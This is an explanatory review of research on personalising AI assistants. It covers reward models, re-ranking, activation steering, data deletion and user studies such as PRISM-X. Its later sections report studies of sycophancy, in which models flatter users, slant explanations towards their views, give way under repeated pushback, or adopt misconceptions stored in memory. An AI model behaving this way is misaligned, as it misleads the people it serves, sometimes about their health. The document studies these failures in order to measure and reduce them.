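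Their own method, LoRe, appeared to solve this, but a later test did not reproduce the gain. With fewer than four examples per newcomer on average, LoRe originally predicted 71.0% of choices overall, against 62.5% for a reward model with no personalisation. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran it on the same dataset in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, it scored 60.0% and the unpersonalised model scored 60.1%. The two teams built on different base models, which may explain part of the difference. With results this inconsistent, LoRe isn't yet a reliable way to learn what someone wants from a handful of ratings.

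Lee and colleagues' own method accounts for uncertainty. It represents each user as a range of likely preferences, which is wide for people who have made few or inconsistent choices. If the user's weights fall on components that favour different answers, the method also moves its prediction towards 50%. In the example above, brevity and reassurance favour different answers, so the correction lowers the predicted chance that Priya prefers the short answer from 77% to 70%.

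The method of Lee and colleagues correctly predicted 95.3% of choices by simulated users with very different tastes, compared with 90.4% for an unpersonalised model. On PRISM's real people, the scores were closer, at 61.8% and 60.1%. The method also reduced the average difference between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. This improvement was more useful, because an assistant with a better estimate of how likely it is to be wrong can better decide whether to ask the user.

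Modelling a person's preferences as a mixture of components shared with other people works less well for anyone with unusual preferences. If no mixture matches what the person likes, collecting more of their ratings will only find the closest available one.

### Choosing among several answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is re-ranking. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model predicts a score for each, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. The chatbot's weights stay the same for everyone.

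Re-ranking works only if one of the candidates suits the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested whether this happens on nine datasets, including headlines, tweets and long answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given some of the user's history or a summary of it, and wrote up to 64 candidates for each prompt. The researchers measured how closely each candidate's wording matched what the user had written. The best match kept improving as the number of candidates grew. A real product couldn't select answers this way, because it wouldn't have the user's own version to compare them with, but the result shows that the candidates included well-matched answers.

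Ordinary reward models mostly failed to pick the answers that suited the user. The best of four such models achieved at most 23% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. These models score general quality, and all the candidates were fluent and on topic. On some tasks, adding candidates led to worse choices, because each one was another chance to pick an answer that looked good in general but didn't suit the user.

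Ma and colleagues then trained a very small ranking program that reuses the numbers the chatbot has already computed for the prompt, the user's history and each candidate answer. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did even better after training on the same data, but scoring the candidates with it took about as much computation as writing them. Scoring with the small program takes almost no extra computation, although the chatbot still has to write 64 answers to deliver one.

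These results measure how much a model sounds like the user more than how well it helps them. Matching someone's wording makes sense for a tweet in their name, but a good answer to a medical question may look nothing like what the patient would have written.

### Steering the model while it writes

Activation steering needs only one answer. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. To find a direction for "luxury", for example, developers collect answers that would suit people with expensive tastes and answers that would suit people on a budget, run both sets through the model, and train a probe to tell them apart from the activations. The probe's own numbers give a direction v. While the model writes, the system changes the activations h like this:

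> new h = h + d × v

The direction is the same for everyone, and only its strength, d, is specific to each user. A positive d moves the answer towards luxury, and a negative d moves it towards budget.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) tested steering on five small open models with questions about restaurants, travel, recipes and gifts. The answers reflected a preference more as the steering strength, d, increased, but beyond a certain strength, which differed between models, the writing got worse. They mostly steered one preference at a time, because too much steering makes a model unstable. They also had to define each preference as a scale between two extremes, so "cuisine" ran from Asian to American.

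Fourteen people then tried three ways of setting d. They could move a slider, compare pairs of answers before the chat, or let the system adjust the strength from their reactions. The correlation between the preferences participants had stated and those the chatbot's answers expressed was 0.46 with the slider and 0.59 with the comparisons. It was weaker with automatic adjustment (0.26) and with ordinary prompting (0.11), and neither was statistically significant.

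The comparisons could still go badly wrong for an individual. One participant's setting ended up near the budget end of the scale, and they had to keep asking for "reputable or designer options". Participants didn't rate any of the three designs significantly higher than ordinary prompting for satisfaction or sense of control. Six liked the slider best, five the automatic version and three the comparisons. One participant felt judged when the chatbot assumed a preference they didn't have, and two wanted to edit what it had learned. Bo and colleagues displayed the learned strength on screen, which ordinary products don't do.

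Steering requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't steer it unless the company offers a control. Researchers have used steering to change what a model has encoded about its user.

### Comparing the methods on one task

*Beyond a Global Norm* (July 2026) compared seven methods for matching a model's output to each person's sensitivity to toxic language, none of which need further training. Some changed the prompt, some steered the model as it wrote by changing its activations or its choice of words, and some re-ranked finished answers. Steering could adapt the text to individual sensitivities, but methods that matched people's sensitivity better could make the writing less fluent or lose some of the model's knowledge.

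The study also warns that a better average score may not mean the model has adapted to individuals. If most people dislike toxic text, a model that becomes milder for everyone will score better without personalising anything. Averages can also hide worse results for some demographic groups. The user profiles combine people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector that can score text as toxic because of its dialect or merely because it mentions an identity. A profile may therefore record the detector's bias as the user's sensitivity.

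*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) started from a questionnaire. In a nationally representative sample, 959 Americans rated how similar they were to the people in 57 short descriptions. The researchers turned the ratings into scores on 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and tradition, each relative to the person's own average. They then chose 152 profiles, eight for each value, that were as different from each other as possible.

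Across 1,501 scenarios, selecting the values relevant to a query worked better than giving the model the full profile. This fits what Lu and colleagues found about models using preferences where they don't apply. The profiles were deliberately extreme, so the benefit for more typical people could differ. Selection also adds a decision that a user would want to see, because someone could check all 19 of their scores and still not know which ones had affected an answer.

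### What a user could read, correct or delete

| Method | What it needs from the user | Main cost | Can the user read and correct it? | Can the company delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile in the prompt | A description, or chats to summarise | Longer prompts | Yes, if the product shows it | Yes, along with any notes or chats it came from |
| P-DPO | Preference pairs collected before training | Training the model | No, the embedding is a list of unnamed numbers | The embedding yes, its effect on the shared model no |
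| Personalised reward model with re-ranking | Roughly 10–20 comparisons, with mixed results from fewer | Writing and scoring several answers | Partly, if the components have reliable names | Yes for people who joined after training, only partly for the rest |
| Activation steering | A slider setting or a few choices | Little per answer, once developers have found the directions | Yes, if the direction has a clear name | Yes, if the user's data did not help create the direction |

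Preferences stored as text are the easiest to correct. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which is about recommender systems, gives the example of a user who deletes a dislike that the system wrongly inferred, or adds an interest in horror films. Reward models can also put preferences into words. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes one that writes a persona and a list of scoring criteria for each user. In a test with little data per person, its rankings matched the reference rankings slightly better than those of a general model almost 30 times its size.

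Learned weights are harder to interpret. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), each weight represents how much a person values one criterion. Training finds these criteria but doesn't name them, so a user who adjusts a weight may not know what it controls. For example, if GPT-4 gives the label "formal" to a criterion that also rewards long answers, a user who turns it down will get shorter answers without knowing why.

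Whether deleting a person's weights removes their influence on the model depends on when their data arrived. If Tom joins after a company has trained its reward components, his choices affect only his own weights, and deleting those removes what the reward model learned from him. If Chloe's choices helped to train the components, or the shared parts of a P-DPO model, deleting her weights leaves that influence in place. Removing it reliably requires retraining without her data. Until then, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) point out in *Separable Expert Architecture*, attackers may be able to find out whether a model's training included someone's data, or to extract some of it.

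Three researchers at Microsoft AI propose keeping everything personal to a user in a separate file of about 2–5 MB. The file holds steering directions, a small add-on to the model's weights, and a record of which specialist parts of the system suit that user. The shared model never trains on any of it, so deleting the file removes the user's influence on the answers.

When Schneider and colleagues removed a user's file, the answers matched the unpersonalised ones in 82–89% of checks. With half the allowance for random variation, the figure would have been 17–24%, so the case for the method depends more on its design than on this test. They tested only four invented users, each with a different field of interest, and the personalisation was moderate. A company also can't add the design to a model that has already been trained on user data. Keeping what the system has learned about a person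 in one file makes that information easy to delete, but also easy to steal.

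## Do people prefer the personalised answers?

Many results so far come from tests in which a program played the user or graded the answers. The most direct test with real people is PRISM-X, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues published in May 2026. Participants chose a model fitted to them more often than a generic one, but only slightly more often than a model trained on everybody's ratings.

### Four models, two years later

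PRISM-X returned to people who had already given detailed feedback on chatbots for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In that earlier study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023 about themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Most of them then talked to a selection of 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at every turn. Each person rated about 49 answers on average.

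Two years later, 530 of these people returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. All four used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. One was generic, one had information about the individual in its prompt, one had been fine-tuned on pooled preferences, and one had been fine-tuned towards the individual (P-DPO is a method of this kind).

| Version of the model | Share of first choices |
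|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the individual | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Prompted with information about the individual | 17.7% |

If people had no preference, each version would get 25%. Even a real preference depends partly on how a researcher asks about it, because the version people rated highest was not always the one they would pay the most for.

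### How much of the gain was personal

The individually tuned model led the generic one by 9.8 percentage points. The model tuned on pooled preferences led it by 6.5 points, two thirds as much, without any information about the individual user. Individual tailoring therefore accounts for the other 3.3 points. Among people who chose one of the two fine-tuned models, about 53% chose the individually tuned one.

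A gap of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. If each of the 530 people counts once, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points either way, so the true benefit of individual tailoring could be nothing or almost 10 points. The personal model's lead over the generic one is too large to dismiss as chance.

The original PRISM survey suggests why pooled training did so well. People mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely around an average of 54. A model can learn shared preferences from anyone's ratings, and needs data about an individual only for preferences that vary from person to person.

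The data about each person was also limited. There were only forty-nine ratings, and they were two years old. About three in five of the original conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject, as the researchers had requested, and the answers someone prefers about abortion may not predict much about how they like a recipe explained. A company with years of someone's chats would have more data, but it would also have to work out which parts were still true.

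PRISM-X shows why the choice of comparison matters. Volunteers in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, which looks much more impressive than the PRISM-X result. But some of that advantage may have come from changes that nearly all of the volunteers would have liked, because the test didn't include a version tuned to their pooled preferences.

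### Longer answers and a small model

Answer length explains much of the ranking of the four models in PRISM-X. The fine-tuned models gave longer answers, and the prompted model gave shorter ones. In the original PRISM study, the researchers told every model to keep to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

These preferences may still have been sound, since a longer answer may contain more that is useful. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers of deliberately different quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges picked the better answer 66.9% of the time. The researchers then collected 300 new judgements on pairs with the lengths reversed, but concluded that even this could not fully separate a liking for length from a liking for substance.

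*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and length, politeness and positive wording each had little influence alone. The effect of length may have been larger in PRISM-X because its four versions of one small model differed in few other ways.

If people mainly wanted longer answers, a length setting could have given them most of the benefit. It would need no rating history or profile, and users would know exactly what it did.

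The small base model limits what we can learn from PRISM-X about commercial assistants. The finding that personalised prompting ranked last probably transfers least well, because a model with 8 billion parameters may use a profile more clumsily than a larger one would. The gain from pooled training also matters less for commercial assistants, because their developers have already trained them on many human preferences.

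The small difference between individual and pooled training seems more likely to hold, because it depends partly on how much people's wishes overlap, which a bigger model doesn't change. But a more capable model might learn more from the same 49 ratings. PRISM-X therefore gives good reason to ask for evidence when a company says personalisation improves its assistant, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory makes their answers worse.

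### People also rewarded flattery

Fine-tuning made the models more flattering and more relationship-seeking, meaning that they behaved more as if they wanted a bond with the user. Participants favoured both traits, so they may sometimes have chosen a fine-tuned model first because its answers were pleasant to read rather than because they helped.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same attraction in two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than answers that did not simply take their side, and trusted the sycophantic model more. People are the best judges of which film suggestion they like, but the advice they prefer about a quarrel or a sore knee may be worse. Their first choice doesn't show whether the answer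 they prefer is also the better one.

### Tests with larger models

Two studies from 2026 tested personalisation with more capable models and real people, and got different results.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 people. They divided personalisation into three steps: extracting facts about the user, deciding which facts matter for a new question, and writing the answer. Human judges checked each step.

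The extraction step often went wrong. Judges found problems with an additional 22% of the facts extracted from real chats compared with simulated ones. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" from a single request for a translation. In another 16%, the model had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

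Models also classed too many facts as relevant. The human judges thought about 20% of the facts should affect the answer to a given question, while the five models selected 40–60%. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives the example of an assistant that recommends a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

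For the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the facts that most of the human judges had considered relevant, but the judges still rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while personalisation made the answers of the smaller open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, worse. The two commercial models are far more capable than the one in PRISM-X, though newer ones have since replaced them. Their results suggest that a stronger model can avoid the harm that prompting seemed to do in PRISM-X, but doesn't gain much from prompting.

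The study has an important weakness, though. Three judges decided what 47 strangers would like, and the strangers hadn't asked the questions, which came from a separate dataset. The judges agreed with each other only moderately. Someone who had asked the question might have valued a detail that a judge thought unimportant, or been annoyed by one that the judge thought harmless.

In the other study, people judged answers to their own questions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a tool the team built to write reports on scientific literature. It infers a profile of the user from papers they pick, then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. The user can edit or switch off any line of the profile and any suggestion before the tool starts writing.

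In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and tailored parts of the reports. The suggestions they disliked were most often too narrow. Some profile statements overstated a researcher's expertise or applied a point from one paper to all of their work.

The 73% figure has no unpersonalised baseline. An earlier pilot with five people did include one, and all five preferred the personalised report to one from the generic tool on which MyScholarQA is based, though they liked the personalised and generic suggestions about equally. The sample is tiny, but this is the most favourable result here for personalisation by prompt, and it came from a tool that showed people its guesses and let them correct those guesses first. Participants also had a clear reason to make corrections, since a report takes minutes to write and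 a bad one wastes that time. Someone asking a quick question might not bother to correct the tool's guesses.

### What people say they want

PRISM-X participants preferred active personalisation methods to passive ones. The 21 researchers' comments are consistent with this, since several researchers wanted to describe themselves once and have the system use that description from then on.

Whether people want personalisation depends heavily on the question. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025 about 60 tasks. Two thirds wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", but only 21% wanted one when asking for help with a short piece of Python code. Interest was higher for travel and job-hunting than for legal or technical questions. A system that personalises everything will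 therefore often personalise answers when most people don't want it to.

More than half of the participants said they would turn on each of four forms of personalisation. These ranged from writing their own instructions to letting the chatbot use anything the company knew about them. This is compatible with the lukewarm view of passive methods in PRISM-X, because a person can be willing to switch something on and still feel uneasy about it.

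Black participants worried more than White participants about stereotyped answers, averaging 6.4 compared with 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. They also worried more about answers that were too generic, at 6.2 compared with 4.8. Women worried more than men about both. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because turning personalisation on risks stereotyping and turning it off leaves people with answers written for somebody else.

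In a separate field study, the researchers had 800 people put 13 set questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. Participants wanted more tailored cuisine suggestions than they got. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who received a usable answer from it. For most of the other topics covered by both studies, such as films, the chatbots' suggestions varied more than people's stated wishes would justify. But the measure counted any departure from the five most common suggestions, so it included random variation between replies as well as tailoring.

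Attitudes also changed with experience. After looking through what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91% of participants said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, when they had seen personalised answers to all the questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Part of this drop may be because the researchers had told everyone to turn personalisation on for the study, and some people may just have wanted their old settings back. Participants may also have understood the two questions differently. Still, the size of the change is a reason not to treat someone's agreement in a settings menu as a lasting preference.

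### Why simulated users mislead

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to play the user. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested this by having simulated users also choose among the four PRISM-X models. The simulated users ranked the models correctly overall, but they picked a particular person's favourite only 32–40% of the time. People's own choices were consistent 69% of the time.

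A program can rank the models correctly without knowing anything about individuals. If it picked favourites at random in proportion to the real shares, it would reproduce the ranking almost perfectly and match a given person's choice about 26% of the time. A program that always picked the individually tuned model would be right 31.8% of the time, about the same as the worst simulated users. Even the best simulated users had learned only a little about how participants differed, which is what a test of personalisation needs to measure.

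The same pattern appears in simulated survey answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models came close when asked for the overall distribution of answers to a long-running US social survey, but when guessing one person's answer they usually did worse than simple statistical baselines and at best matched them.

Giving the model a fuller description of the person doesn't solve this, according to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026). The study compared a language model with a predictor that predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. Both made their largest errors on mostly the same questions, with a correlation of 0.71 across 133 questions. In another dataset, a model's answers typically varied about half as much as people's. Simulated users like these are too close to the average person to stand in for people with unusual tastes.

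Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and gave the same roles to 31 language models. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, seldom complained when the assistant made a mistake, and rated it too highly. Such users would therefore be an easier test of a personalised assistant than people who mention an important preference once, in passing, or not at all.

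The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The tasks are different, but an error that large would hide a benefit as small as the 3.3 points in PRISM-X.

Simulation can also exaggerate how much a chatbot adapts. When Wang and colleagues stated the user's race in the prompt, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of the White ones. In the field study, only one of the 400 ChatGPT users got that recommendation, although half of them were Black. A company relying on the simulated result might try to correct a stereotype that its real users rarely see, and so make its answers more uniform.

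Language models that grade answers have similar problems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, every model used as a judge gave personalised answers higher scores than people did. Several open models favoured answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while people barely cared either way. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges. This link is tentative because it rests on only five models, but it suggests that a developer who uses one model both to write and to grade answers could end up rewarding that model's habits.

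Balepur and colleagues found an even larger gap. With simulated researchers as users, an automatic judge preferred MyScholarQA's personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons, but the five people in the pilot had liked both kinds about equally. The team then asked four language models to predict what each of the 21 interviewed researchers would like, based on the material the researchers had seen and examples of earlier reactions. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common reaction. Of 31 personalisation papers the team reviewed from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology conference, only two included a study with real end users.

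## When does personalisation turn into telling people what they want to hear?

An assistant that knows its user can explain things in words they understand, but it also has a better idea of what would please them. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or disagreement. Suppose Tom has a sore knee and wants to run his marathon next week. Encouraging him may be good advice if the knee is only stiff, but it is sycophantic if the knee is swollen and gives way on the stairs.

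### Telling sycophancy from fair agreement

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a three-part test for sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must express a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the answer must move towards it, and the move must make the answer less reliable, for example by dropping a caveat or accepting a false assumption. An answer is not sycophantic if it sympathises with Tom about the race but still sends him to a doctor, or if it changes because he has supplied new evidence. Deciding whether an answer has become less reliable takes judgement, and the researchers have tried their test on only 48 examples.

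Questions with known answers allow a stricter test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts endorsing a user's mistake as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, which rules out ignorance as the explanation. The study also separates agreement from praise, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other. For example, an assistant might call a user's training plan impressive and then correct it.

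*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy that matter for personalisation. One is agreement sycophancy, in which the assistant is too affirming. For example, a user describes a row with his sister in which he was plainly at fault, and the assistant tells him he was right to stand his ground.

Perspective sycophancy means shaping an explanation to match the user's views. Suppose Tom asks how rent caps work, and his assistant has inferred that he leans left. It might spend three paragraphs on tenants who can stay in their homes and half a sentence on landlords who stop building. A right-leaning user might get the opposite. Every statement in both answers could be true, because the slant comes from selective emphasis. This is harder to spot than flattery because Tom never asked the assistant to agree with him.

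### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and Park's study is valuable because it used real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 people talked to a chatbot in their daily lives. They sent about 90 queries each on average, according to *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT EECS news article about the study. The researchers then compared five models with and without the chat histories, using personal advice to measure agreement and explanations of political topics to measure mirroring.

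Four of the five models tested became more agreeable when they had the user's context. A condensed memory profile had the largest effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement sycophancy by 45%. User context did not raise agreement sycophancy in GPT 5.1, so a model can have information about its user without becoming more agreeable.

The political explanations moved towards a person's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Participants said the models' guesses about their politics were right about half the time. This form of sycophancy could therefore grow as models get better at working out what people believe.

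Thirty-eight people is a small sample. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so part of the increase may come from having a long conversation in the prompt.

### Is it the profile or the length of the chat?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages. The researchers wrote each message to tempt a model into agreeing with one of 953 invented people from PersonaMem-v2. The messages concern facts, morals, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's own work and the nature of AI, and they vary in how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. The researchers labelled each claim in advance, for example as invalid or contested, so that the grader could allow for justified agreement.

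Adding a profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Adding 32,000 tokens of neutral conversation lowered it by 1.45 points, so length alone can't explain the effect of the profile. The wide range also means a user's risk depends heavily on which model they use.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, ran a similar check on debates with Qwen3 235B. Neutral text had no effect when a user disagreed with the model. When the prompt contained only a few demographic details about the user, such as age and education, an automatic judge found the answer more open to the user's opinion than an unpersonalised one in 83.5% of comparisons, even though these details had no bearing on who was right.

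Using invented people lets researchers change the profile and keep everything else the same. But invented people have tidier beliefs than real people, and the SycoDrift messages were meant to provoke agreement. The results show how much a profile can change a model's behaviour under pressure to agree, not how often this happens to users.

Measured rates of sycophancy can differ greatly depending on the test. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They counted a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic, and the median failure rate across 18 models was about 97%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, instead used an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. In results quoted by Willison (2026), it found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations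 overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Those figures don't show how much personalisation contributed.

### Warmer words and changed advice

Kelley and Riedl also measured tone separately from substance. They gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's demographics and personality, then had GPT-4o mini compare the personalised answers with generic ones. If personalisation made no difference, GPT-4o mini would pick the personalised answer half the time.

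On questions asking for personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. The personalised answers were gentler but challenged people more, often by using the user's traits to suggest a different explanation. The researchers had removed the background details from these questions, so the profile may simply have given the models context they otherwise lacked.

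They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, choosing cases in which the top reply had blamed the poster. Personalisation again made the answers warmer and more hedged, but did not change how much responsibility they assigned to the user.

In debates, by contrast, personalised answers were more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. In longer debates, one model defended a position for ten rounds while another attacked it. Telling the defender about its opponent did not significantly increase how often it gave in, but the defender gave in significantly more often when the opponent also used made-up personal experience. The same happened when a simulated user with a long-term goal kept arguing for something they wanted now. An assistant may therefore give Tom frank advice at first and abandon it after he has explained several times why his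 case is special.

### How a corrected mistake becomes a stored belief

Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions, but their user profiles contained traits, not mistaken beliefs. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a mistaken belief is in memory. They created chats in which a simulated user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morals, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. Among questions the model had answered correctly without any context, they counted a response as sycophantic if the model switched to the wrong answer that the user's misconception supported.

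GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when the prompt contained the full chat, and on 41.2% when it contained Mem0's notes on the chat instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The researchers attribute most of the increase to the step that extracts notes from the chat, which tends to save what the user said and leave out the assistant's correction. Suppose Tom says that stretching cures torn cartilage and his assistant explains why it doesn't. The note may contain only "believes stretching cures torn cartilage", and the assistant then bases its next answer on that note. On moral questions, Mem0 produced nearly the same rate whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user admitted the mistake,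 the rate fell to 6.9%.

Replacing the notes with short summaries of what both sides said cut Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. The summaries could not handle contradictions that build up over months, so they may work less well in a real product. The test was also unusually concentrated, with Mem0 supplying only 1.3 notes per moral question on average. In a store of several hundred notes, the mistaken one might never reach the prompt.

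Extraction may also help explain why condensed profiles had the largest effect in Jain and Park's study, since a profile can include a person's opinions but leave out the discussion that qualified them.

### Where the pressure comes from

Assistants tend to tell people what they want to hear partly because they are trained on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with a false belief. The size of the effect is given by the e^(βr) formula from the first section, where a larger β means a harder push towards high scores.

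Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If agreeing answers score 1 point higher than correcting ones and β is 1, training raises the odds to 0.25 × e, or 0.68, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. If β is 3, it agrees 83% of the time. If correcting answers score 1 point higher instead and β is 1, agreement falls to 8%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a 1-point advantage for agreeing answers with β at 1 raises that to under 3%.

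To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

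*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that human preference data favours agreement only weakly. The average bias can be small because reward models favour correction on most questions, even though training still increases agreement on the questions where they favour agreement.

Adding a profile to a finished model makes it more agreeable, which a weak bias in the training data does not explain. The profile may help the model predict what the person would like. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, the models were more open towards invented users who seemed likely to want validation. Models may also give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that they often adopt a false claim even when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user. A stored opinion might then influence the answer whether or not agreeing would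 please anyone. Both explanations are probably partly right.

User ratings can strengthen the pressure to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI released the update partly because people in a small trial had liked it, much as PRISM-X participants favoured flattering models.

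OpenAI said at the time that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Results from Jain and Park and from SycoDrift now provide some evidence of one.

### Irrelevant facts and missing suggestions

An assistant can also overuse what it knows about a user without agreeing with anything they say. It may mention Tom's marathon when he asks for help with a tax form, or suggest only running holidays when he wants ideas for a week away. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google warns that Gemini may connect unrelated topics, as in the first example. It calls this "over-personalization" and asks users to give such answers a thumbs-down. That could work for the tax form, where Tom can see the mistake, but he can't see which holiday ideas the assistant left out.

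*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a framework called PRISK to test 13 models for irrelevant personalisation, narrowing and sycophancy. All three problems got worse with personalisation, mainly because of user profiles. PRISK measures narrowing with Useful-Item Recall. Recall usually means the share of relevant items that a system returns. If there were ten good holiday ideas for Tom, a generic answer that included six of them would have a recall of 0.6, while a personalised answer that included four would have a recall of 0.4, even if Tom liked all four.

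*OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with memory for irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. Across 30 configurations, memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The models also gave more than twice as much attention to the stored memories as to the user's question, which may explain why irrelevant facts appeared so often. The conversations were synthetic, and such mistakes may be less common with real users' questions.

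*PersistBench* uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much unrelated memories influence an answer. An item counts as a failure if any of three answers scores 3 or more. The median failure rate across models was 53%, but GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the items and one version of Qwen3 235B failed on 91%. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories between items at random, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models were most likely to bring in an unrelated fact when it seemed connected to the question, for example through a shared theme or phrase.

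### What could reduce it

A filter on Tom's profile needs to keep facts about his situation and remove his opinions about medicine. Withholding the whole profile whenever someone asks a factual question would be the simplest remedy, but the safe answer to Tom's factual question about painkillers depends on the warfarin in his notes.

In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that tries to do this. A language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and decides whether the question is objective or personal. The system then keeps the memory, drops it, or rewrites it with a label that marks it, for example, as a belief and not an established fact. They tested the filter on *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which measures whether assistants ignore, limit, update or use memories appropriately.

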